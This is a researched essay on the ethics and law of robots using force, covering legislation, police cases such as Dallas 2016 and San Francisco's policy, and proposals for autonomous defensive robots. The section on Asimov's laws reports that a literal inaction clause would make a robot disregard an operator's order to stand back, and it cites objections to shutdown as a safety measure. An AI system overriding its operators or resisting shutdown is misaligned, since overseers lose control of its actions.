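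Asaro gives a longer version of this argument in a preliminary draft, *Will #BlackLivesMatter to Robocop?* (Asaro, 2016). He derives four conditions for lawful force from two United Nations texts on policing, a 1979 code of conduct and a 1990 set of principles. The force must be necessary to prevent someone's imminent death or grave injury. Officers must apply it discriminately, which requires them to identify who poses the threat. They must also keep it proportionate and be accountable to the public for it.

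Asaro accepts that a machine can aim and fire a weapon with some accuracy. He doubts that it can judge whether to fire, because recognising a threat means working out what a person is able to do and intends to do. Even trained people disagree about this. When Los Angeles police officers stood trial for beating Rodney King, experts went through the video frame by frame and interpreted a movement of his ankle, as he lay face down under the blows, as a sign that he meant to get up and fight. An engineer who builds a threat detector has to choose between expert interpretations like this and the public's. Asaro leans towards the public's, since people need to know which of their own movements will look threatening.

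Objects are hard to interpret too. American toy guns must have orange tips, but anyone can remove them, and police have shot people in playgrounds and in the toy section of a Walmart. Almost anything can be used as a weapon, and some people carry real weapons for harmless reasons, such as Sikhs who carry a knife as part of their religion. People who are deaf, mentally ill or having a seizure may not respond to orders as an officer expects. The man in the care home raises a stick that he normally uses for walking, and he may have dementia and believe that he is fighting off a burglar.

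The claim about what machines can recognise dates from 2016 and could become obsolete. Asaro's legal objections depend less on technology. He argues that American laws on police use of force fall short of international standards, for example by allowing force merely to make someone obey a lawful order. A robot that followed local law perfectly would then violate human rights, and its designer would share the blame. Better cameras would not solve that problem, and people would still have to decide who should be held responsible for a wrongful injury.

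The argument is weaker against remote control. If an officer watches through the robot's camera and decides when to act, a person is making the judgement. Opponents of remote-controlled force need a different reason. The Policing Project reports one such concern, that officers may be more willing to hurt someone they see on a screen. Asaro's argument also has little bearing on most rescues, because a robot that has to recognise that a building is on fire does not have to decide whether the person inside means harm.

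### The argument from nonmaleficence

Another argument would apply even to a robot with perfect judgement. Nonmaleficence is the principle in medical ethics that a doctor should first do no harm. In its strict form, it forbids directly harming any individual, even to protect many others, so a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five. The principle treats causing harm as worse than allowing it, so a robot may stand by while one resident beats another but may not sprain the attacker's wrist to stop the beating.

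Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics differs from strict nonmaleficence because it forbids a robot both to injure a human being and to let one come to harm through inaction. In the care home, a robot would break Asimov's law whatever it did. Under strict nonmaleficence, the answer is clear, and the robot does not have to weigh one person's injuries against another's.

Ethicists apply the principle to robots through the duties of the people who use them. A nurse has a duty not to harm her patients, and she can't escape it by giving the work to a robot. Before she delegates a task, she needs good reason to think the robot will act in keeping with her duties. The more the robot decides for itself, the more its designer has to build those duties into it.

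This leaves room for some rescues. A surgeon's incision would otherwise be an injury, but it is acceptable because the operation helps the same patient, who has agreed to it. Bruising someone while pulling them out of the road might be acceptable on the same grounds, with their consent presumed. Spraining the attacker's wrist would not be acceptable, because the benefit goes to someone else. The argument therefore permits and forbids roughly the same things as the Policing Project's contact rule.

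The strict principle forbids too much, though. Nurses sometimes hold a violent patient to protect others, and most people think they are right to. If a care robot should have the same duties as a nurse, it should arguably have the same permission. A defender can answer that the permission depends on a nurse's judgement, which the robot lacks, but this is Asaro's argument, and it would no longer apply to a robot that judged well.

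The line between causing and allowing harm also blurs when a robot has a job. If a surgical robot leaves a sponge inside a patient, it has caused the infection that follows, because removing the sponge was part of its job. If a care home installs a robot to keep residents safe, and families rely on it, a robot that stands by while a resident is beaten looks more like the surgical robot than like a stranger who fails to help. A manufacturer could avoid this responsibility by never offering the robot as a guard, but then it could not sell the robot as protection.

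### The makers' pledge

In October 2022, six robotics companies published an open letter titled *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*. The signatories were ANYbotics, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree Robotics. They hoped their robots would become "co-workers in industry and companions in our homes", and warned that "untrustworthy people" could misuse them.

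Robert Playter, then chief executive of Boston Dynamics, was worried about "makeshift efforts by individuals" to arm robots bought on the open market, according to Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022). He argued that society would not broadly accept robots unless people could trust them. That gives a company that hopes to sell robots to families good reason not to arm them, but it doesn't show that force by robots is wrong in itself. The company's pledge is also about weapons, and a gripper that closes on someone's wrist is not a weapon in the usual sense.

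Boston Dynamics has since supported broader legislation. When legislators introduced a Massachusetts bill on armed robots, the company said in a statement printed by The Robot Report, a trade publication, that it had helped develop the bill. One of the company's lawyers testified for a later version in July 2025, according to *Experts support Massachusetts bill to ban weaponized robots* (Wessling, 2025). Unlike the pledge, the current House bill would also make it a crime to restrain someone with an unarmed robot.

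### Bills on armed robots

The Massachusetts House passed that bill, H.5444, by 155 votes to 1 on 20 May 2026. LegiScan's *MA H5444* (2026), a bill-tracking record, lists no action after the bill's referral to the Senate's Ways and Means committee the next day. The formal session was due to end on 31 July. On 30 November, Guariglia (2026) wrote in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, an article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, that Americans had no laws protecting them from armed police drones and robots.

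The Massachusetts Legislature's bill *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026) makes it a crime to manufacture, sell, possess or operate a robot with a weapon mounted on it. The minimum sentence is 18 months. The bill defines a weapon as any device "designed to threaten or cause death, incapacitation or physical injury", which would not normally include a robot's hand. But a separate clause makes it a crime to use a robot to "physically restrain or to attempt to physically restrain another person". That clause applies "whether or not acting under color of law", so it also covers police officers.

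The exceptions for police are narrow. Officers may use an armed robot to deal with explosives. They may also use one for "the destruction of property" if there is "an imminent threat of death or serious bodily injury". A third exception, for testing and training, refers to itself, apparently because of a drafting error. A police robot could therefore blow open a door to reach hostages, but it could not shoot the hostage-taker or hold him down. The law firm Mintz, in *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026), describes the bill as allowing police to use robots in "emergency situations involving imminent threats", which makes the permission sound broader than it is.

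The clause on restraint has no exception for saving a life. Pulling a pedestrian away from a bus may count as moving her rather than restraining her, but using a robot to hold a man back from the edge of a bridge is restraint on any natural reading. Still, a prosecutor would be unlikely to charge the rescuer, and a court might accept a defence of necessity. The bill is stricter here than the Policing Project's contact rule, which would allow the robot to hold him.

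The bill may also be weakest against the robots its supporters have most reason to fear, those that grab people unprompted. The offence requires a person who "knowingly" uses a robot to restrain someone, and the owner of such a robot may not have known that it would do so. The clause might therefore not apply to that owner, even though it would apply to an operator who deliberately uses a robot to stop an attack.

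California's AB 2681 passed both chambers of the state's legislature in 2024 with no votes against. It would have fined people between $100 and $2,000 for making, selling or operating an armed robot, according to CalMatters' *AB 2681*, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In New York, the proposed Responsible Robotics Act would ban civilians from arming robots but exempt the police and the military, according to Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*. Another proposed bill, the New York State Legislature's *An Act to amend the executive law*, would bar police agencies from using armed robots or unarmed ones that may cause injury.

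### Emergencies, and whether permissions spread

The main objection to a ban is that it can lead to deaths. Newsom (2024), in his *AB 2681 Veto Message*, gave the example of "armed and barricaded suspects". Police sometimes use less-lethal force from a remotely operated robot to drive a suspect into the open or protect officers. Without the robot, officers may have to go in with guns, which makes a death more likely. Supporters of lethal police robots usually cite the case of an active shooter, according to the Policing Project.

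The objection is hard to answer in such a case, taken by itself. If a robot could have stopped an attack but a rule kept it from acting, the rule took away the victim's best chance of escaping harm. ACLU California Action (2024), the ACLU's state lobbying arm, responded to the veto by calling armed robots "remote-controlled killing machines" and "unnecessary". That does not answer Newsom's example, which was about less-lethal force.

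Opponents argue more persuasively that a permission meant for emergencies will spread to ordinary police work. Once a department owns an armed robot and has trained people to operate it, using it takes little effort and keeps officers out of danger. If officers also find it easier to hurt someone they see on a screen, they may start to use the robot where they would once have waited or talked. A ban could then prevent more harm than it causes, even if it leads to a death in some rare emergency.

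The evidence for this is mixed. According to the Policing Project, American police have not killed anyone with a robot since Dallas, so lethal use has not spread quickly, although public opposition may be part of the reason. Newsom, however, described less-lethal use as something agencies already do, and police may try to drive a suspect into the open before anyone is about to die. Asaro recounts that a North Dakota bill to prohibit arming police drones passed in 2015 only after legislators amended it to allow tasers and tear gas. This shows that legislators can narrow a ban before it takes effect, but not that police then used more force. Nobody in this debate cites a comparison of police use of force before and after a department acquired such robots, and the Policing Project wants more research before anyone lifts the moratorium.

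The reply is weaker against allowing force for rescue, because a robot that may use force only for the good of the person it touches gives the police little new power over suspects. But a care home short of staff at night might call it rescue whenever its robot kept a restless resident in her chair.

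## The case for human-controlled force as a last resort to save life

Some people who share many of these worries would still keep an exception for emergencies. They argue that a person may use a robot to apply force, even lethal force, if someone is about to die and nothing milder will prevent it. The person using the robot makes the decision and answers for it afterwards. The police chiefs of Dallas and San Francisco have defended this view, and some civil-liberties lawyers and philosophers accept it in rare cases. Its legal basis is a set of tests that predate police robots.

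### The tests for lawful force

The main international statement of the tests is the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990), one of the two texts from which Asaro drew his conditions for lawful force. Under the test of necessity, police may use force only if non-violent means have failed or have no promise of working. Amnesty International's *Use of Force* guidelines divide this test into two questions, whether police need force at all and how little will be enough.

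Proportionality limits the harm even when nothing milder would work. If police can stop a fleeing shoplifter only by shooting him, they have to let him go. Under the imminence requirement, police may fire in defence of themselves or others only when the threat of death or serious injury is imminent. The principles also allow gunfire for a few related purposes, such as arresting someone who poses such a danger and resists. But police may kill intentionally only when it is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life".

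Suppose a care worker is steering the care home robot when the man starts swinging his walking stick. The danger is imminent because the blows are already landing. Before she makes the robot grab his wrist, she should consider whether shouting or moving the robot between the two men would be enough. Spraining his wrist is proportionate to preventing a fractured skull, but not to stopping him from breaking a vase. Once he drops the stick and calms down, the robot has to let go. The UN text addresses law enforcement officials, so the care worker would have to rely on her country's law on defending others, which usually applies similar tests.

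The UN principles are not a treaty, but many of their key rules are widely regarded as binding international law, according to the Geneva Academy's *Use of Force in Law Enforcement and the Right to Life*. The European Convention on Human Rights is looser in one respect. According to *The use of force in law enforcement ops* (2016), it permits lethal force when "absolutely necessary" to make an arrest or put down a riot, as well as to defend someone from unlawful violence. In the United States, the test is whether the person posed an imminent threat and whether lethal force was a reasonable last resort. According to the ACLU, the type of weapon, whether a robot, a gun or a fist, generally makes no legal difference unless it causes shocking suffering or is likely to hit bystanders.

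The UN rule on intentional killing refers only to firearms, so read literally it doesn't cover a bomb on a robot's arm. But it would be strange if police could avoid the rule by choosing an explosive, and Amnesty International treats the duty to protect life as a principle for lethal force in general. Every kind of force must be necessary and proportionate, including a robot's grip.

### Dallas, July 2016

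On 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army reservist, shot and killed five police officers at the end of a Dallas rally against police shootings. He retreated into a community college building, where officers negotiated with him for hours. After the talks broke down and the two sides exchanged fire, police attached about a pound of C4 explosive to a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal (2018). They detonated the explosive near Johnson, killing him. Experts told The Texas Tribune (2016) that American police had never before used a robot to kill someone.

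David Brown, the police chief, said "we saw no other option" and that the alternatives would have exposed officers to "great danger", according to WGBH's *Using a Robot's Bomb to Kill, Dallas Police Set a US Precedent* (2016), which also reports his claim that Johnson had material for explosives. Brown had ruled out trying to arrest or shoot Johnson as too dangerous, according to Police Magazine's *Dallas Chief Details Why Gunman was Killed with Bomb, Dismisses Critics* (2016). McGurty's *Dallas police chief defends use of robot to kill gunman* (2016) reports his belief that any hesitation would have given Johnson a chance to harm more officers. At a news conference covered by DW, Brown said "this wasn't an ethical dilemma for me" and that officers had improvised the plan in 15 to 20 minutes.

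The killing passes the test of proportionality more easily than some of the others, because Johnson had killed five people and was still shooting. Brown also mentioned the officers already dead. Their deaths were evidence of what Johnson might do next, but they alone couldn't justify killing him, because the UN rule permits killing to protect life, not to punish.

It is harder to show that the bomb was necessary. Brown's reasons count against sending officers in or exposing them to get a clear shot, but less against pulling everyone out of the line of fire and waiting, or sending the robot in with something other than a bomb. Johnson may have been too dangerous for either alternative. He and the negotiators were at opposite ends of a 44-foot hallway, where investigators later found 118 shell casings. A man with explosives might also have threatened people well beyond the hallway.

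The official investigation did not settle this publicly. In January 2018, a grand jury declined to charge the officers. Prosecutors there must put every police shooting to a grand jury, according to CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges*. A grand jury decides whether to bring criminal charges, so its decision does not establish that every milder option would have failed. News organisations had asked for the surveillance video and negotiation transcripts, but the authorities refused because the investigation was still open. The public case for necessity therefore depends largely on Brown's account.

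### San Francisco, 2022

Unlike the Dallas police, who improvised, San Francisco's police asked for written permission in advance. A California law, AB 481, requires police to get their local governing body's approval for certain equipment, including remote-controlled robots, and for how they use it. An early draft of San Francisco's policy would have barred robots from using force against anyone, but the police department asked for a change, according to Tech Newsday's *San Francisco considers arming law enforcement robots* (2022).

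The replacement allowed deadly force when the risk of death to the public or officers was imminent and "outweighs any other force option", as quoted in The Rutherford Institute's letter of objection, *San Francisco Police Department's Proposed Use of Equipment Policy* (2022). The wording is muddled, since a risk can't outweigh an option. It required the risk to be imminent but did not clearly require officers to try or even consider using less force.

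San Francisco's legislature, the Board of Supervisors, tightened the wording before approving it, then reversed its decision a week later. The table follows the official record in the board's *Ordinance No. 257-22* (2022).

| Date | Rule on deadly force by robots | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 29 November 2022 | Allowed if a risk to life is imminent and alternatives have failed, or officers conclude that they would fail. One of three senior officers must authorise it | 8–3 |
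| 6 December 2022 | "Robots will not be used as a deadly force option" | 8–3 for the ban, then 11–0 for the whole policy |
| 13 December 2022 | The same ban | 10–1, final passage |

The November version came close to the UN test of necessity. Officers didn't have to try every alternative, but they had to evaluate the alternatives and conclude that none would work. Only the chief, the assistant chief of operations and the deputy chief of special operations could authorise deadly force.

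In the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022), Chief William Scott called the robots "a last resort option" for an age of mass violence. The department had no plans to give them guns. It wanted to be able to send one with an explosive charge to breach a building and incapacitate or disorient an armed person inside, and it acknowledged that the charge could kill.

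Protesters gathered outside City Hall, and Supervisor Dean Preston complained that the public had had too little time to comment, according to Fortune's *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots* (2022). Five of the eight supervisors who had approved the November policy then voted for the ban. Some colleagues objected that nothing substantive had changed in a week, which seems fair. The reversal is good evidence that the public disliked the idea, but it doesn't show that a robot could never meet the legal tests.

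### The present policy, and force since 2023

The ban took effect on 22 January 2023 in the San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy* (2023). The department's web page still included the ban in May 2026. The board had sent the question back to its Rules Committee, so supervisors could reopen it, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned at the time.

The ban covers only deadly force, so it is narrower than the early draft's. Officers may use robots in "criminal apprehensions" and "critical incidents", and the section on robots doesn't prohibit an operator from using one to release tear gas or pin someone down. The department's general rules on force would still apply.

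The department's 2022 statement classed a breaching charge as intermediate force, or as a higher level if it caused serious injury or death, so nobody could be sure whether a charge was deadly force until it had gone off. The present policy still lists a robot attachment that fires water from a steel tube with a shotgun shell, and authorises breaching equipment for hostage rescues and barricaded suspects. Officers who use breaching equipment to open a door could kill someone behind it without having chosen to use the robot as a deadly weapon.

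San Francisco police used small throwable robots seven times in 2025 to locate suspects, without injuring anyone, and used their other robots only in training, according to the department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2025 Annual Report* (2026). They also deployed drones about 1,122 times between January and August. The department reports that it has no weaponised aircraft or vehicles.

Police elsewhere have used robots to apply less-lethal force. In September 2024, a man wanted for a parole violation barricaded himself in a motel room in Lubbock, Texas, and shot at officers. A police sniper wounded him, but he was still armed, so officers sent in a bomb-disposal robot, according to KFI AM 640's *Texas Man Shoots At Police Robot; Robot Dodges Bullet, Teargases Him* (2024). The man threw a blanket over the robot and fired at it. The operator released tear gas into the room, and the man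 climbed out of the window. The operator then drove the robot onto him, pinning him to the ground, according to WORLD's *Policing robots make the rounds*.

Using the gas fits the last-resort position well, since negotiation had failed and the man had nearly hit an officer. Pinning him with the robot needs a separate justification, because by then he was wounded and outside. If he still had the gun, pinning him may have saved him from being shot again, but if he had dropped it, officers could perhaps have arrested him by hand.

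### Armed robots that rescue the wounded

The First Geneva Convention of 1949 protects wounded soldiers and military medics from attack. Because armies sometimes attack them anyway, the laws of war let medics carry small arms to defend themselves and their patients without losing that protection. Retter (2024), in *Should military robots designed to evacuate injured soldiers from the battlefield*, argues for extending this permission to robots that carry casualties to safety. One such robot, the Battlefield Extraction Assist Robot, has a human operator. Retter assumes that future robots would decide for themselves when to use force, but most of her reasons for arming them apply equally if an operator decides.

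Her argument is strongest for defending patients. A wounded soldier may be unable to protect himself, and the Convention obliges others to protect him. A robot that carries him through gunfire but can't respond to an attacker may fail at the job the army sent it to do.

Defending the robot itself is harder to justify, because a machine has no life to lose. Retter answers that a disabled robot can't collect the next casualty. She points out that the Convention protects medical vehicles even when they are empty, for the sake of the care they have yet to give. Her argument is reasonable on a battlefield where wounded men are waiting, but in ordinary policing it would usually fail the imminence test, because the people the robot might save later are not yet in danger. The shots the Lubbock man fired at the robot could not by themselves have justified killing him.

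Retter would require strong safeguards. A robot is more durable than a medic and has no instinct for self-preservation, so it can wait until someone shoots before it responds. It can also place itself between the attacker and the patient. It should be able to communicate and use non-lethal options first, and use lethal force only as a last resort.

Under the United Nations principles, police officers must normally give a clear warning before they fire, with time for the person to obey it, unless the delay would endanger them or others or a warning would be pointless. A police operator in a safe place can rarely claim that the delay would endanger her, which suggests that she should be even more willing to warn.

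The permission Retter defends is also narrow. Medics may use weapons only against unlawful violence, not to resist capture or to stop the enemy from checking that their work is really medical. A robot that shot at soldiers making such a check could lose its legal protection. The robot would also have to defend an enemy patient against its own army, and an army might not want to pay for a robot that does that.

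A human operator would remove the need to turn these rules into code, but would still have trouble seeing clearly through smoke and poor video. Retter concludes that armies should keep using human medics or unarmed robots until the technology works well enough, and that people should accept legal responsibility for the robots before anyone deploys them.

### Whether distance weakens the case

Officers often justify shooting someone by the danger to themselves. A robot's operator in another room may not be in danger, and would then lose that justification. Ryan Jenkins, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, says in Marketplace's *Real-world RoboCop* (2022) that police may also act to protect someone else. That justification can still apply when the operator is far away, because the operator's distance doesn't reduce the danger to a hostage.

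The reply works for hostages, but Brown was talking about danger to officers, comparing the bomb with plans that exposed them to gunfire. Once a robot could reach Johnson, police also had to consider what else it could do, such as deliver gas or a telephone, or keep watch. A robot that lets police kill without risk to themselves may also let them safely try something milder, so police who have one should have to meet a stricter test of necessity.

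The UN principles recommend protective equipment such as shields, helmets and bulletproof vehicles "in order to decrease the need to use weapons of any kind". In Massachusetts, state police sent a robot dog called Roscoe into a house to look for an armed suspect, who shot it three times. Officers then used tear gas and the man surrendered, according to Digital Trends. The state police believe the robot may have prevented a gunfight. This one case shows that police can avoid killing by keeping their distance, but not how often this would work.

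Time also limits the argument for lethal robots. In Dallas, officers needed at least 15 minutes just to devise the plan. A gunman moving through a school could kill many people before a slow bomb-disposal robot arrived. If police have time to send one, they often have time to try something else. The exception makes most sense when a long standoff suddenly turns deadly and the robot is already in place. Even then, an explosive would be a poor choice if a hostage were close to the captor.

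American courts can consider how police used the time they had. In *Barnes v. Felix*, the Supreme Court chose to judge an officer by all the circumstances rather than only the moment of threat. *Looking Beyond the Moment of Threat* explains that this wider test can help either side. A suspect's lawyer could point to an hour in which police might have sent in gas, while the officers could point to the people the suspect had already shot.

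### The ACLU's warnings and the replies to them

After Dallas, the ACLU accepted that killing by remote control might be appropriate in "certain extraordinary situations" where the law would allow lethal force anyway. Like other critics, it feared that robotic force would spread to ordinary police work, because emergencies like Dallas are much rarer than the other situations in which police might be tempted to use it. The ACLU's California lobbying arm took a stricter position in 2024.

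Defenders can point to San Francisco's record. Government Fleet reported that Supervisor Rafael Mandelman told critics the city's police had owned robots since 2010 without using one to kill. That is some evidence of restraint, but those robots were not weapons, and the department had never trained its officers to treat them as weapons. The ACLU is concerned about machines built and sold for killing, which vendors were already promoting by citing Dallas.

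Defenders can also point to the safeguards in San Francisco's November policy, especially the requirement that a very senior officer approve each use, which would make routine use difficult. But seeking approval adds delay, which matters if the danger is imminent, and the approving officer may know only what the operator reports.

Jenkins finds a standing policy more worrying than the single improvised killing in Dallas, because a policy authorizes such force regularly. Yet the UN principles require governments to make rules on force in advance, and they are right to, because supervisors can debate a written rule in public and investigators can later check whether officers followed it. Dallas police had a quarter of an hour to improvise in a desperate situation. A city that doesn't want its police to improvise like this needs a rule, which may be a ban such as San Francisco's or the Policing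 Project's wider moratorium.

The ACLU also warns that remote officers lack the all-round view and intuition of someone in the room, and that a weak signal or a hacker could interfere with their control. An operator who is not afraid for her life can look longer before acting, which partly makes up for a narrow camera view. This helps less when a hostage has seconds to live, and not at all if the connection fails.

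Less-lethal weapons may be the hardest problem for the last-resort position. The ACLU expects police to overuse them more than lethal weapons because officers think less is at stake, even though tasers and similar weapons have killed many people. Oakland's police wanted robots with shotguns but chose pepper spray instead after public opposition. Allowing robotic force only in response to a threat of imminent death would have prohibited most uses of that spray, while banning only deadly force would leave those uses to ordinary police discretion.

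## The case for robots that defend or rescue people on their own judgement

An operator needs time to notice an emergency, interpret the camera picture and choose a response. The pedestrian in front of the bus may have two seconds, and the care home resident being attacked with a walking stick not much longer. Some engineers and philosophers therefore think a robot already at the scene should be allowed to act without waiting for a human decision, and some of their arguments imply that it should be required to.

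### Asimov's inaction clause

The idea that robots have a duty to intervene goes back to Asimov's First Law of 1942, under which a robot may not, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm".

In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, Winfield (2025) explains what the inaction clause adds to the ban on injury. Winfield, a roboticist who has tested the idea on small robots, imagines a robot that sees someone about to walk into a hole in the pavement. If the law only banned injury, the robot could stand still or turn aside, since neither would injure anybody. The inaction clause requires it to predict what will happen to the person too, and so to consider colliding with him to keep him out of the hole. Winfield calls this being "morally proactive".

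The collision also brings the two halves of the First Law into conflict. If the man sprains his ankle when the robot hits him, the robot has injured him, but if it stands still, it has let him fall. Asimov ranked the First Law above obeying orders, and both above the robot's own survival, but he didn't rank the two halves of the First Law.

A designer could rank the ban on causing injury against the duty to prevent harm. If the ban comes first, the result is strict nonmaleficence, and the robot lets the man fall into the hole. If preventing harm comes first, the robot may break his leg to save him from a bruise. Comparing the two harms is more sensible, and it works fairly well at the hole, where the same man suffers either way. In the care home, the robot would have to weigh an injury to one man's wrist against one to another man's skull. Asimov's law doesn't settle that comparison, because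 the attacker, as a human being, is protected as fully as his victim.

Because the First Law outranks orders, a robot that expects someone to come to harm must ignore an operator who tells it to stand back. Taken literally, the inaction clause removes the human control that the last-resort position depends on.

Few people propose building Asimov's laws as written, but supporters of intervention keep his point that doing nothing is also a choice that can harm people. Scheutz and Malle, who study how people judge robots, expect robots to face situations in which none of their actions, "including inaction", can prevent harm to people, so designers can't avoid it in these cases by making the robot stop.

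### Robot self-defence and its conditions

*A Broad View on Robot Self-Defense* (Cooney, Shiomi and colleagues, 2023) defines robot self-defence as force that protects "a person in the robot's care" from an attacker, when the threat of physical danger is immediate and "safe retreat is not possible". Despite the name, the definition excludes robots that defend only themselves, which people can repair or replace. It also excludes rescuing someone from an oncoming bus or a fire, where there is no attacker.

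Each condition narrows the permission. The requirement that the victim be in the robot's care probably excludes a delivery robot that passes a stranger being robbed. It does little to settle whom the robot in the care home should protect, because both men are residents. The requirement of an immediate threat rules out grabbing someone who might turn violent later. Under the rule on retreat, a robot that could get the victim out through a door would have to do that before it pushed anyone. This is stricter than much American law. Cooney and colleagues count 28 states in which a person has no duty to retreat from an attack in a place where they may lawfully be.

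Cooney and colleagues are mainly interested in robots whose main job is not defence, such as care robots, cleaners and self-driving cars. A robot might clean 99 per cent of the time and defend someone once or twice in its working life. The argument for giving it this duty is that no one else may be there to help. Attackers choose the time and place, bystanders have their own safety to think about, and the police are usually minutes away. A cleaning robot in a car park at three in the morning does not get tired or cold, and it would not be risking its life by stepping in.

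The robot can respond in milder ways before it uses force. It can message the police, announce the attack aloud, call for help, sound a siren, flash lights or record what is happening. It can also try to calm or distract the attacker, negotiate with him or stand in his way while the victim escapes. Cooney and colleagues reserve force for attacks in which these responses fail or come too late, such as when an attacker with a knife already has hold of someone who can't break free.

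Some supporters of robots that intervene on their own judgement add two tests that concern the robot itself. Intervening must be likely to do less harm than standing by, and the robot must be confident enough that it has understood the scene and can stop the attack. The second test matters because a weak robot that grabs an armed man and loses its grip may only make him angrier.

In their closing story, set in 2044, a man comes at a woman with a knife as she walks home. Her self-driving car blocks his way, sounds an alarm and floods the area with red light, but does nothing more because her country doesn't let vehicles use force. When he catches her, the building's caretaker robot pushes him back and holds him. Moments later, the police take control of the robot remotely. On this version, the dispute with supporters of human control is about whether the robot may act alone for the few seconds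 before the police take over.

Cooney and colleagues also answer those who would rather let harm happen than cause it. In the trolley problem, a runaway vehicle will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one person who has done nothing wrong. But the man with the knife has created the danger, and doing nothing abandons an innocent victim. This is a good answer when it is clear who started the fight, as they assume in their main case. They admit that the case is less clear if the victim provoked the attack or both people are attacking each other.

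Cooney and colleagues acknowledge other risks. Victims of domestic violence may not want help because they fear what the attacker will do later. People may be slower to run if they expect a robot to save them. Violent crime rose in the United States after states widened the right to self-defence, and Cooney and colleagues warn that defensive robots could also lead to more violence, though they doubt that unarmed robots would have the same effect as people with guns.

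### Welsh's tests for moral competence

Machine ethics is the attempt to build moral decision-making into machines. In *Ethics and Security Automata*, Sean Welsh, a philosopher and software developer, applies it to robots that use force. He includes military and police robots as well as civilian robots with everyday security functions, such as childcare. A robot minding toddlers might have to hold one back from a road or stop another from hitting a baby. Welsh argues that robots can and ought to use force under certain conditions, when it makes people safer. He proposes "reasonable person" tests to measure a robot's moral competence.

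In his doctoral thesis, *Exploratory moral code*, Welsh (2019) borrows a method from software engineering, where programmers often write the tests before the program. He first defines moral test cases and then develops code that passes them. In the code, particular features of a situation trigger duties. When two duties clash, the code compares the outcomes by their "moral force", which is roughly the amount of good or harm, and by a ranking of human interests. The ranking has six tiers: fairness, autonomy, basic physical needs, basic social needs, exploration and wants. Welsh gives the tiers lexical priority, which normally means that an interest in a higher tier outweighs any amount of a lower one.

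In the care home, the ranking leads to the same conclusions as the test of proportionality. An intact wrist is a physical need, while a vase is presumably only a want. A sprained wrist and a fractured skull belong to the same tier, so the larger injury counts for more. The man on the bridge is a harder case. If the list runs from the highest tier to the lowest, autonomy outranks physical needs, and the robot should let him jump unless it has reason to think the choice isn't really his. Many people would reject that result, but because the ranking is written down, they can object to it before anyone sells the robot.

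Welsh is cautious about how soon this could work. Interviewed by Bartneck (2020) for the podcast episode *The Good Robot*, he said that his code was certified on about 70 test cases. In each one, someone had already given the program a logical description of everything relevant, which a robot on a street would not have. The law also has gaps, which courts fill by asking what a reasonable person would have done. Welsh called reproducing that judgement a "huge challenge" that might take 40 or 50 years. Language models have since become much better at applying loosely worded standards, so his estimate may be too long, but a robot would still need to work out what is happening in front of its camera.

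In the same interview, Welsh advised designers to start with morally obvious actions, such as clearing the dishes when asked. Designers who followed that advice would teach a robot to pull a child out of the road well before teaching it to restrain an attacker.

### Empowerment

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, want to avoid verbal rules altogether. They object that robots can't interpret words such as "harm", and that even lawyers argue about what harm is. Progress in language models has weakened the first objection since 2017, but not the second. They also object to switching the robot off as the usual safety measure, because it may be doing something vital or may have to act to prevent an injury.

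In place of rules, they give the robot a quantity to maximise. Empowerment measures how far a person's actions can change what that person goes on to perceive. In its simplest form,

*E(r) = max I(A; S | r)*

*r* is the current state of the world, *A* is the person's next action and *S* is what they perceive afterwards. *I* is mutual information, which measures in bits how much the perception reveals about the action. The maximum is over all the ways the person might choose between actions, so empowerment depends on what they could do rather than what they actually do. If *n* actions reliably lead to *n* different outcomes, empowerment is log₂ *n*.

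Suppose the pedestrian at the kerb can step in any of eight directions. Her empowerment is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If the robot holds her arm so that she can only shift between two positions, her empowerment falls to 1 bit. If the bus kills her, it falls to zero permanently. A second or two at 1 bit is a small loss by comparison, so the robot should pull her back.

An article in The Conversation by one of the researchers describes restraint as "a short-term loss of empowerment", whereas a serious injury could remove empowerment altogether. The robot would generally avoid pushing people but could push someone clear of a falling object, even if the push hurt them.

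The robot's judgement depends heavily on how far ahead it looks. Salge and Polani illustrate the measure with a horizon of three time steps. If the bus is four steps away, a robot with that horizon would account for what the pedestrian loses by being held but not what she gains.

The full proposal has the robot try to preserve three quantities that roughly correspond to Asimov's laws: the person's empowerment, the person's influence over the robot, and the robot's own empowerment. In one simulation, a laser blocks a person's path but can't damage the robot, and the person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam. In a computer game that colleagues built on similar principles, a companion character killed enemies that were about to shoot the player, even though it had no rule about defending the player.

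The game also shows what the proposal leaves open. The companion saved itself first because the player had more health, but a family buying a robot bodyguard would probably want a different order. It killed the enemies because their deaths preserved the player's options and the enemies' own options didn't count, but a real attacker is a person, whose options presumably do count. The basic model includes only one human, so a designer would have to decide how to add up two people's empowerment and whether attacking someone reduces a person's share. If everyone counts equally, the robot would not take blame into account, and it might lock the victim in her room if that removed fewer options than holding the man with the stick.

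Empowerment also doesn't measure pain. A bruise that leaves the pedestrian free to move reduces her empowerment by almost nothing, yet the pressure limits in ISO's standard are based on pain. A robot guided by empowerment alone would therefore need a separate limit on force.

The article in The Conversation argues that the principle would at least prevent robots from confining people for their own protection, because confinement reduces empowerment. It would count against a care home robot keeping a restless resident in her chair all night. But if the robot predicted that she would otherwise fall and die, the same calculation could favour keeping her there. Salge and Polani don't claim that empowerment fully accounts for ethical behaviour, and they treat it as secondary to the robot's main task.

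### What people in Japan and the United States accept

Cooney and colleagues reviewed 107 publications and found none that dealt directly with defence as a secondary job for social robots. They then surveyed 304 people in Japan, through a recruiting agency, and 307 in the United States, through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. They kept 299 responses from Japan and 249 from the United States after removing those that were incomplete or gave the same score throughout.

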